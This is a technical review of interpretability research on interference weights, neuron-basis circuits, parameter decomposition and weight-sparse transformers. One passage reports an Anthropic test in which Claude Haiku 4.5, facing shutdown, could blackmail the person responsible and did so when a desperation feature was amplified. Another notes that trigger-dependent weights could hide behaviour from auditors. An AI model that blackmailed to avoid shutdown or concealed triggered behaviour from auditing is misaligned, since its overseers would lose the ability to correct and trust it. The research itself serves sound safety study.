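The full model beats uniform guessing by 4.94 nats, so removing 85% of the weights loses about 1.4% of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights first worked much worse. The 50 million weights left after removing 85% are still about 17 times as many as the original model's parameters. With only 1% of the weights, roughly the original parameter count, the model performed badly.

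A better measure probably wouldn't make much difference. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent were still helpful when Turner and colleagues counted only statistically clear cases. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed together, so effectiveness couldn't separate them.

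Many of the helpful weights contribute very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% for 99%. Keeping only the 2.43% would leave about 8 million weights, just under three times the original number, which might be manageable if each one were easy to interpret. But 2.43% of the sample is fewer than 200 weights, and removing many weights together can have a different effect than removing them individually.

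Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense in this basis, meaning that it needs too many connections between these particular units. They think better units are more promising than better filters. For example, one connection between units for parts of speech could replace thousands between units for individual words. Their result is evidence against the hope that removing interference from the connections between today's features will be enough. It doesn't rule out a simple description of the model, since several transcoder features were polysemantic and the attention heads probably were too.

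### Filters for larger models

Nobody can test every virtual weight in a large model. A transcoder with 30 million features, like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has hundreds of trillions of feature pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features. They therefore used their toy model to compare substitutes that take less computation. These were much better at keeping the weights that matter most to the loss than at finding every real weight.

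One substitute is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. If the source and target features have activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and the virtual weight between them is $V_{st}$, it is

$$V_{st}\,\frac{E[a_s a_t]}{E[a_t]} .$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by how strongly the target is active. If the two features are never active together, the score is zero, however large the virtual weight. Turner and colleagues say that many pairs of connected features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were never active together across millions of tokens, so this score would remove many of the model's weights.

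The same rule can remove important inhibition. If a "known person" feature always keeps a "can't answer" feature silent, the two never appear together, and the weight that does the silencing scores zero. Turner and colleagues avoid this for some weights by calculating what the target would have done without the inhibition. *Circuit Insights* (2025) raises a further objection, that TWERA can differ greatly from the original weights and depends on the dataset. A connection can then rank highly mainly because two features often occur together. (Another option is to learn which connections to switch off while training the transcoder, as Drori (2025) did in *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders*.)

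An imperfect filter can still be useful. Claude distinguished similar-looking features, such as the two for "green", with the help of downstream connections ranked by TWERA. Anthropic also used the method on several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model blackmail when amplified. This is a single case, but the right feature could be identified from the filtered weights and not from the usual descriptions.

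### Can safety research ignore interference weights?

Olah and colleagues think interference weights can probably be ignored when the aim is to check alignment, meaning whether a model's goals and behaviour are what its developers intended. Interference weights are a by-product of compression, and training doesn't favour them. A model's strategy for deceiving someone, for example, would presumably depend on weights that training reinforced. But Olah and colleagues say they aren't fully convinced, and that a general analysis of a model's weights may be possible only if interference can be ignored.

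One reason for doubt is that interference may contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network gives the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues first explored this link in toy models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied it with the same 100 features in 20 dimensions.

Such a network is vulnerable because it relies on cancellation that holds for ordinary inputs but that an attacker can prevent. If all 100 directions have length 1, their typical overlap is at least 0.2. When 99 of the features each change by 0.05 with random signs, their effects on the remaining feature mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. But an attacker can choose each sign to match the sign of the overlap, so that nothing cancels. The total is then $99 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 1$, as large as if the remaining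 feature were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis found that toy networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except where features sat in opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, roughly halving the average interference between different features. In ResNet18, an image classifier, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is weaker because resistance training could simplify activations in other ways, and they could not change superposition directly in a real network.

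Other results support this mechanism as a partial explanation. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted attacks on small networks with known features from the overlaps between those features. Their predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with attacks found by a standard search. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but not necessary. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that training against attacks can make a network more robust while increasing the number of features it effectively uses. This doesn't fit a simple rule that less superposition means more safety.

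Interference weights matter little for explaining how a model handles ordinary text, but a claim about what an attacker could make the model do has to account for them. They are also hard to identify reliably, including for alignment work. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness on about 537 million tokens of training text. If a weight matters only after a trigger phrase that never occurs in that text, its measured effectiveness will be zero, like that of a weight that does nothing. A filter that removes interference would remove that weight too, so an auditor looking for hidden behaviour in the filtered model would not see it.

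## Are neurons good enough units after all?

Learned features leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and the weights between them contain a lot of interference. Researchers may therefore have given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues make the strongest case for this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They found that small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account for some behaviours as well as similarly small sets of sparse autoencoder features do.

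### A circuit for grammar

Arora's team used subject–verb agreement as their main test. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Harder versions add other nouns, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where "cars" should not affect the verb. For each of the four versions, the team chose circuits using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether one noun is singular or plural, then tested the circuits on 40 new pairs.

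They measured the model's behaviour by $m$, its score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average over the dataset and let the rest of the model run as usual. Let $m(C)$ be the result, $m(M)$ the result for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the result with every neuron averaged, and $m(\overline{C})$ the result when only the circuit's own neurons are averaged. Then

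$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Despite the name, its completeness is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. Suppose the intact model scores 4 and the fully averaged model scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.6 and the model without the circuit scores 0.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1.

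About 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures, counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, circuits made of neurons were also about as small as circuits made of learned features.

### Before and after the down-projection

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they measured the wrong thing. Llama's MLP layers are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two signals:

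$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}h .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$ is a smooth variant of ReLU, where $\sigma(z)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases. The neuron activations are the 14,336 entries of $h$. The last matrix, the down-projection, turns them into the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier work on circuits used these outputs as its "neurons".

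Circuits made of true activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output numbers. If one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, the down-projection multiplies its activation by a column of 4,096 weights, most of them nonzero, which spreads that information across thousands of output numbers. Arora's team hypothesize that the difference in circuit size arises because the nonlinearity gives $h$ a privileged basis that the output lacks. The attribution scores fit this hypothesis. Activations had more extreme scores than the other representations, so the top few captured more of the total effect.

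### What RelP does

Using true activations closed most of the gap between neurons and learned features, and a better attribution method closed the rest. The team first used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two activation values. They then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which they had developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues did in *RelP* (2025). RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten the team had used for integrated gradients.

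RelP treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant set by the current input. For example, $\mathrm{SiLU}(2)$ is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, so RelP uses a slope of 0.88, which reproduces the output exactly, instead of the true slope of 1.09. It also holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed. When a gated neuron multiplies two signals, say 3 and 2, the usual value-times-slope calculation gives each a contribution of 6, for a total of 12, although the product is 6. RelP halves each contribution. In a model without biases, the contributions then add up correctly from layer to layer.

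RelP can estimate the effects of replacing activations much better than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on sentences in which a model has to work out who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. But on a public benchmark that covers whole attention heads and MLP layers, Arora and colleagues found that RelP only tied on average with a form of attribution patching.

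RelP also doesn't solve cancelling paths. In the earlier example, where a neuron excites the output directly and inhibits it through a later neuron, RelP's fixed multiplier equals the true slope, so the neuron still gets a score of zero. Arora's team tested their finished circuits with real ablations in the original model. Those tests would show that something important was missing, but not which neuron.

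### Few neurons, many connections

A circuit also needs connections, and these were much less sparse. Arora's team took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and estimated how much of the output passes along each connection between them:

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{A_{s \to t}}{a_t}\,A_t .$$

Here $a_t$ is the target neuron's activation, $A_{s \to t}$ is the part of that activation that comes from the source, and $A_t$ is the target's own attribution score. If the source supplies 2 of the target's activation of 4, and the target adds 3 to the output, the flow is 1.5. The best version counted only direct effects, blocking paths through other MLP layers.

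Exceeding 80% faithfulness required about 100,000 connections. (The paper reports this as 10% of the candidates, but 1,000 neurons have only about 500,000 pairs, which would make it 20%.) For anyone who hopes to interpret the connections between neurons, this figure matters more than the 200 neurons, because a person can look through 200 labels but not 100,000 weights.

### From Dallas to Austin

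Arora's team also asked the chat version of the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to infer Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. They kept the neurons responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, and excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit. Of the remaining 257, they selected 23 by hand because their automatic labels seemed especially meaningful.

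The 23 neurons formed six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had found the same groups in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. Arora's team multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4, and for five of the groups this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Multiplying the "state" group's activations did not change the top answer.

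Across 50 questions of this kind, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Huang's team had found no comparable neuron in GPT-2 XL. On these prompts, at least, other neurons don't cancel or replace what this one does.

The rest of the example is weaker evidence. Nobody has explained the other 234 neurons, and the researchers chose the 23 knowing what they were looking for. Some labels also describe their neurons only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons to words ending in "un".

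### Grouping neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces selection by hand with an automatic procedure. For each neuron and prompt, the procedure calculates how much each earlier token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron adds to the score of each likely next token. It then groups neurons that are similar on both measures, and language models label the groups.

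These profiles capture effects that a neuron's strongest examples and output weights can miss. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons in early layers also often affect words much later in the text. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a correct next token was at an earlier position, so its effect had to travel through attention.

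On the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7%. The procedure also found inhibitory groups. Removing one labelled "not[southern capitals]" raised "Austin" to 98.4%, increasing its odds from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1.

But that label doesn't fit every question. When the answer is Atlanta, also a southern capital, removing the same group seems to have lowered the right answer's probability only from roughly a third to 26.6%. Removing many other groups, including ones labelled for Iowa and Hawaii, had little effect on the Dallas question, possibly because the tracing score adds up five candidates' scores. A neuron that raises all five equally gets a high attribution but doesn't change which one scores highest.

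Arora and colleagues often saw neurons with similar inputs and opposite effects on the output. This is their most relevant finding for cancellation, and they designed their grouping method to keep such neurons apart. With a standard clustering method and 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every candidate token, compared with 0.1% with their own method. So a language model does contain neurons that respond to the same parts of a prompt but have opposing effects on the output. The result doesn't show how much of these effects cancels out, or that any of these neurons does nothing but cancel others.

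### A perfect circuit can leave out the cancellation

The car neuron from earlier shows why a faithful circuit needn't reveal what a neuron's inputs do in general. It has a weight of 1/2 from $n_1$, which responds to cars and dogs, 1/2 from $n_2$, which responds to cars and boats, and −1/2 from $n_3$, which responds to dogs and boats. Suppose we look for a circuit that explains the difference between the car neuron's responses to two pictures.

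| Pictures compared | Activations | Perfect circuit |
|---|---|---|
| a car; an empty picture | (1, 1, 0); (0, 0, 0) | $n_1$ and $n_2$ |
| a car; a dog with a boat | (1, 1, 0); (1, 1, 2) | $n_3$ |

Both circuits have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, yet they share no neurons. The first leaves out $n_3$, and the second consists only of $n_3$, whose sole function is to cancel. All three neurons are polysemantic, but an analyst would have no reason to suspect this from either circuit.

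The grammar circuits have similar gaps. Arora and colleagues list the 100 strongest scores in a circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". The top neuron responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another responds positively to the end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negatively to plural forms in other languages. These neurons can separate "has" from "have" on these sentences and do quite different things elsewhere.

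The list also allows a rough estimate of cancellation. Each score measures how much one neuron's response to the change from singular to plural favours the right verb. Thirteen of the 100 scores are negative, so those neurons favour the wrong verb. Scores in the last layer can be roughly added because its neurons write directly to the output. In that layer, the positive scores on the list add up to about 1.5 and the negative ones to about −0.3, so the ratio of gross to net effect is about 1.5.

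That is mild, but it leaves out thousands of smaller scores. The task also selects a feature that should have a large net effect, whether the subject is singular or plural. We would expect contributions to cancel for the number of the other noun, "cars", because the model has to ignore it. The sentence pairs never change that noun, so we can't tell from the scores whether they do.

The scores also describe only the prompts used to calculate them, so they don't give general weights. Attribution graphs made from learned features have the same limit, and switching back to neurons doesn't remove it.

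### Neurons that remove what they read

Weights can also be studied without prompts. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared what each neuron reads with what it writes. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, one for each of the signals it multiplies, and one writing vector. If the writing vector points the same way as the reading vector that isn't the gate's, the neuron strengthens what it finds in the residual stream, which they call enrichment. If it points the opposite way, the neuron removes what it finds, which they call depletion. Either effect is conditional if the gate reads something unrelated.

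With a cosine similarity of 0.5 as the cut-off, a quarter of the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B wrote in a direction similar or opposite to one they read. In layers 7 to 11, as many as half did. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. All 12 models in the study had mostly positive similarities in the early-middle layers and mostly negative ones in the last few.

Depletion neurons are natural candidates for cancelling what earlier neurons have written. One in OLMo-7B, an openly available model, removes the direction for the word "again". It sometimes activates on text that has nothing to do with "again", and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that unrelated features have accidentally pushed the stream away from that word, so the neuron corrects the error. If so, it removes interference, but it also strengthens "again" in some contexts where the word is plausible, so this can't be its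 only function.

They haven't yet tested any of this with ablations. They also point out that reading vectors at right angles to each other can detect the same concept, and that similar vectors can stand for different concepts. Their detailed examples come from the last few layers, and they picked neurons they expected to be easy to interpret. The method describes neurons one at a time, so it can find a neuron that subtracts a direction but can't show how much of that direction other neurons have added.

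### Do neurons avoid reconstruction error?

Supporters of neurons can reasonably answer some of this by pointing out that neurons are part of the model, so nobody has to train a substitute that leaves errors or absorbs one feature into another. Using the full set of neurons avoids these problems, but keeping only the strongest ones brings error back. When Shabalin and Piotrowski did this in Gemma 3 4B, the neurons they kept reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than a constant average would have.

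Training a linear correction for each layer repaired much of the damage. The model's predictions were then closer to the original than with transcoders, although the MLP outputs were still less accurate. This is good evidence that the strongest neurons carry most of what matters for predictions, though the best results did require some training.

Other comparisons are similarly close. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treated neurons above a threshold as features and reached the conclusion in its title. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, averaged across 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron did at least as well as the best transcoder feature in all eight models they tried. But at practical sizes, attribution graphs built from neurons captured less than those built from the better Gemma transcoders.

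### Could newer architectures help?

Arora's team suggest that gated layers may hold more features without becoming less sparse, and that mixture-of-experts layers go further. A mixture-of-experts layer divides an MLP layer into many small ones, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. In Gemma 4 26B, each layer has 128 experts of 704 neurons and a shared block of 2,112. With eight experts active, at most 7,744 of the layer's 92,224 neurons, about 8%, can contribute at one position. The others contribute exactly zero, so there are fewer terms to cancel.

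Some evidence suggests that these neurons are also less polysemantic. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found less polysemanticity than in ordinary networks, but only in toy models with artificial data. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports the same for language models. In Gemma 4, the neuron that best detected a two-word phrase responded to it in 20.1% of cases. That is much better than neurons in ordinary models, but still far below transcoder features.

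Researchers disagree about what the experts specialise in. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that one expert can serve several subject areas, and that some studies link the router's choices more to particular tokens than to subjects. If an expert handles varied text, its neurons may still have to share features. Shabalin and Piotrowski's early experiments suggest that superposition within a layer remains a problem in these models, and they recommend further study. Nobody appears to have measured whether the active neurons' contributions cancel less than those in an ordinary layer.

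## Can networks be split up by their weights, or trained to have readable ones?

Neurons and learned features are both units of activation, and in both cases the connections between units proved much harder to read than the units. Two other strategies start from the weights. Parameter decomposition divides a trained network's weights into parts that each do one job. Sparse training produces a new network in which nearly all weights are zero.

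### Weights as a sum of components

Suppose three downstream neurons have to detect cars, dogs and boats, using the mixed neurons from the earlier example ($n_1$ responds to cars and dogs, $n_2$ to cars and boats, $n_3$ to dogs and boats). Their weights are

$$W = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A picture of a car produces the activations (1, 1, 0), so six of the nine weights carry a signal. Two of these signals add up to the car neuron's response, and the other four cancel in pairs at the dog and boat neurons. Anyone reading the weights one at a time would have to find those cancellations by hand.

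We can write $W$ as a sum of three matrices, each of which keeps one row of $W$ and has zeros elsewhere. Each is a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$, where $v$ is the direction it reads and $u$ the direction it writes, so it maps $n$ to $u(v \cdot n)$. For the dog matrix, $v$ is (1/2, −1/2, 1/2), and on the car picture $v \cdot n = 1/2 - 1/2 = 0$. The contributions cancel inside the dot product, before the matrix writes anything. Only the car matrix has a nonzero output on this picture, so we could delete the other two without changing the result.

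In this example, each part consists of one neuron's incoming weights. In general, $u$ can spread over many neurons, and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this idea into Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). The method aims to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Each component should also be simple, spanning few layers and having low rank. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It then keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest.

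Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they had a good idea of the right answer. One was the compression model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with 40 features in ten dimensions. APD found a component for each feature, pointing in almost exactly the right direction but about 6% too short. In another network, 50 neurons approximated the function $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 features. APD found a component for each function, made up of the weights to and from the several neurons that computed it. When the 50 neurons were divided between two layers, the components spanned both layers, although more of them mixed two functions. A component can therefore collect contributions that an analyst would otherwise have to trace through many shared neurons.

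APD is impractical for larger networks. Each component is as big as the whole network, so 100 components take 100 times the memory. The results also depend heavily on $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Gradients can also miss important effects when paths cancel.

### Which components can be removed?

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradients with random ablations. Their method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which one can later group into larger components. Small helper networks predict how important each subcomponent $c$ is on a given input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. SPD then runs the network with the weights

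$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c \text{ drawn at random between } g_c \text{ and } 1 .$$

If $g_c = 1$, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If $g_c = 0$, it may be removed completely, partly or not at all, and the output should stay the same in every case. Training keeps the importances as low as possible without changing the output.

SPD recovered the parts of the compression model more accurately, with almost no shortening. On the network with 50 neurons, both SPD and APD found 100 parts in the incoming weights, one for each function, but their results differed for the outgoing weights. APD found about 100 parts there, while SPD found a single block of rank 50 that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD's result came from a poor choice of $k$. However, SPD also split the block into about 100 pieces when the penalty on importance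 was too high. The reconstruction error rose too, which gives some warning, but a language model has no known correct decomposition that could settle such a disagreement.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, then decomposed a complete small language model using a stricter method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). VPD uses both random ablations and an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to ablate the supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

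The adversary matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose 100 pairs of subcomponents contribute +1 and −1 to an output. Removing all 200 changes nothing, so a test that only removed them all at once would wrongly classify them as unimportant. Removing an independent random fraction of each typically shifts the output by about 4. An adversary that removes only the negative ones shifts it by 100. VPD treats two subcomponents as important if they can be removed together but not separately.

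### VPD on a language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 matter at any one position in a text. Doubling or quadrupling the number available didn't increase the number in use, whereas the features of transcoders trained on the same model kept splitting. A language model rated the subcomponents about as coherent as transcoder features when very low importances were ignored.

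The subcomponents also span multiple attention heads. One in the query weights and one in the key weights together direct attention to recent words, and removing their interaction eliminated that attention in every head where it had been strong. An analyst who studied the heads separately would have had to combine findings from several of them to discover this.

The model's loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents switched on, compared with 2.71 for the original. It rose to 2.94 or more with only the important ones on, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also withstood only a weak adversary. After 20 search steps, the predictions had moved by 0.83 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, and after 160 steps they had moved by 25 nats, enough to ruin them. So some subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant still matter in combination.

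Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to require perfect robustness, because an adversary can then rule out a decomposition that is good enough for most purposes. The adversary does this by adding up many tiny interference effects that would never line up in practice, much as an attacker does with an adversarial example. The researchers have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

Bushnaq and colleagues' analysis of "The princess lost her crown" shows how much a small circuit can leave out. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They looked for the fewest subcomponents that preserve this prediction, and found six when they removed all the others and 150 when they used random and adversarial ablation on the others instead. The table gives the probability of "her" under each kind of ablation.

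| Treatment of the other subcomponents | Circuit of 6 | Circuit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| all removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| removed by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. None of them suppresses the parts of the model that favour other words. The circuit of six does better than the model it is meant to explain because those parts have been removed and don't need suppressing. The circuit of 150 is closer to what the model does, but nobody has explained most of it. Even in the smaller circuit, one subcomponent responds to two unrelated things, female names and some scientific text.

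### Do weights add up?

All three methods assume that a network's weights are a sum of parts. Olah and colleagues doubt that this is always true. In their example of two opposite features that share one weight of 2, each feature's separate component would need a weight of 2, so the components would sum to 4 instead of 2.

Defenders of parameter decomposition can treat the weight of 2 as one component that doubles whatever it receives. That works when two features share a weight completely. Olah and colleagues reply that features at other angles share their weights only in part, so treating the shared weight as a unit seems less natural. The block of rank 50 that SPD left whole may be the right answer for that network, but it is no easier to read than the original matrix. VPD's results suggest that splitting weights into sums works fairly well in a small language model, though VPD's limited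 robustness could be partly due to weights that don't combine by addition.

### Training a network with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided having to untangle the weights by training transformers with very few nonzero ones. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

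Limiting the number of nonzero weights changes which solutions training favours. For the car detector trained without boats, weight decay favoured (1/3, 2/3, −1/3), but the limit favours (0, 1, 0), which needs one nonzero weight instead of three. Cancelling a signal takes at least two connections, one to carry it and one to remove it, and both count toward the limit. If a neuron keeps, on average, two of its 2,000 possible inputs, it can't average out interference over a hundred of them, though it can still subtract one signal from another where the task requires it. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao adds that sparse weights are a straightforward way to be sure that a network has no interference weights.

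Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. The circuit for the quotation mark task has 12 nodes (neurons and individual channels) and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the matching mark. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections in total, so a person could check every one.

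Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability.

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it more readable but less capable, while using a wider model improves both. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also served other functions.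 Sparse training therefore reduces the conditions for cancellation but does not remove them.

Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned 70% to 90% of the weights in trained image transformers. The remaining weights were more modular, but circuits that matched the model equally well were no smaller. These networks were much less sparse than Gao's, so the comparison is indirect.

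### Can we read single weights in a sparse model?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this without choosing a task first. For each weight in a sample from the MLP layers, they found the text where removing it changed the predictions most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then only where it applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and to keep working on new text.

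About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in Gao's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The sparse models did much better, but most of their nonzero weights still failed.

These rules also share a limitation with single-neuron ablations. The car neuron's weight from $n_3$ would pass with the rule "dogs or boats", although neither dogs nor boats have a net effect on the car neuron.

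### Small circuits can be unfaithful

Drori replicated the main result in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), using small models trained on children's stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits that looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that the circuits didn't show what the models were doing.

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a sentence about a man and "when" a sentence about a woman. It was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about ten.
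- In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. In the full model, the same head attended strongly to the name.
- Some nodes changed their role. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.
- Some circuits followed the wrong rule. In "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned only on sentences about one man and one woman, where picking the opposite of the second person's gender also works. Many circuits did that and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

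A commenter on Drori's post who had seen similar problems in parameter decomposition suggested that cancellation was responsible. Suppose five nodes contribute +2, −3, +1, +4 and −3 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 1. Keeping only the first node gives a score of 2, and removing only that node gives −1. The first node therefore passes both of Gao and colleagues' tests, because it is enough for the task and the model fails without it. But the other four nodes matter too, and are left out of the circuit only because their contributions sum to −1. An adversary could expose this by putting back the two nodes that contribute −3, which lowers the circuit's score to −4.

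Drori's criticism applies to the pruning, not to sparse training. Drori also set removed activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, and suspects averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. It isn't clear how much of the 16-fold difference would remain under a stricter test.

### Sparse connections between learned features

The same idea can be applied to learned features. In the sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders mentioned earlier, training learns a switch for every virtual weight:

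$$\tilde V_{st} = M_{st} V_{st}, \qquad M_{st} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$. A penalty turns most switches off, so each feature depends on the same earlier features on every prompt. Useful inhibition can remain, because without it the later feature would fire when it shouldn't.

An early trial on a model with 70 million parameters gave mixed results. Many features and connections made sense, but a large share of the features never became active, and features typically had around 100 incoming connections each. Splitting a general feature into specific ones adds connections, since a later feature may need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" where one from "animal" would do. The method also takes its attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.

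### The original network or a substitute?

Parameter decomposition has the better claim to describe the original network, because its components are made of that network's own weights. Any combination of these components is a possible set of weights for the same architecture, so we can edit the model through them. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one subcomponent writes, which made the model more likely to put the letter "o" in emoticons. However, they chose an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning still did better.

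Even if the parts add up to the right weights, the division into parts may be wrong. VPD's graphs also describe how strongly subcomponents affect one another on a single prompt, and one can't calculate the model's output from these graphs. What happens at the neurons is mostly unexplained. Two subcomponents can write opposite amounts to the same neuron and cancel, just as two upstream neurons can. Early measurements suggest that subcomponents interact more simply at neurons than they might have, but Bushnaq and colleagues say the evidence is far from definitive.

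What we learn from a sparse transformer's weights is true of that model, but the dense model we want to understand may work differently. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are encouraging evidence that the two models represent these things in related ways, but not that they compute them in the same way.

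Sparsely connected transcoders are also substitutes, and they may share the tendency of ordinary cross-layer transcoders to replace several steps with a shortcut. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed this tendency in a toy model whose correct circuit was known.

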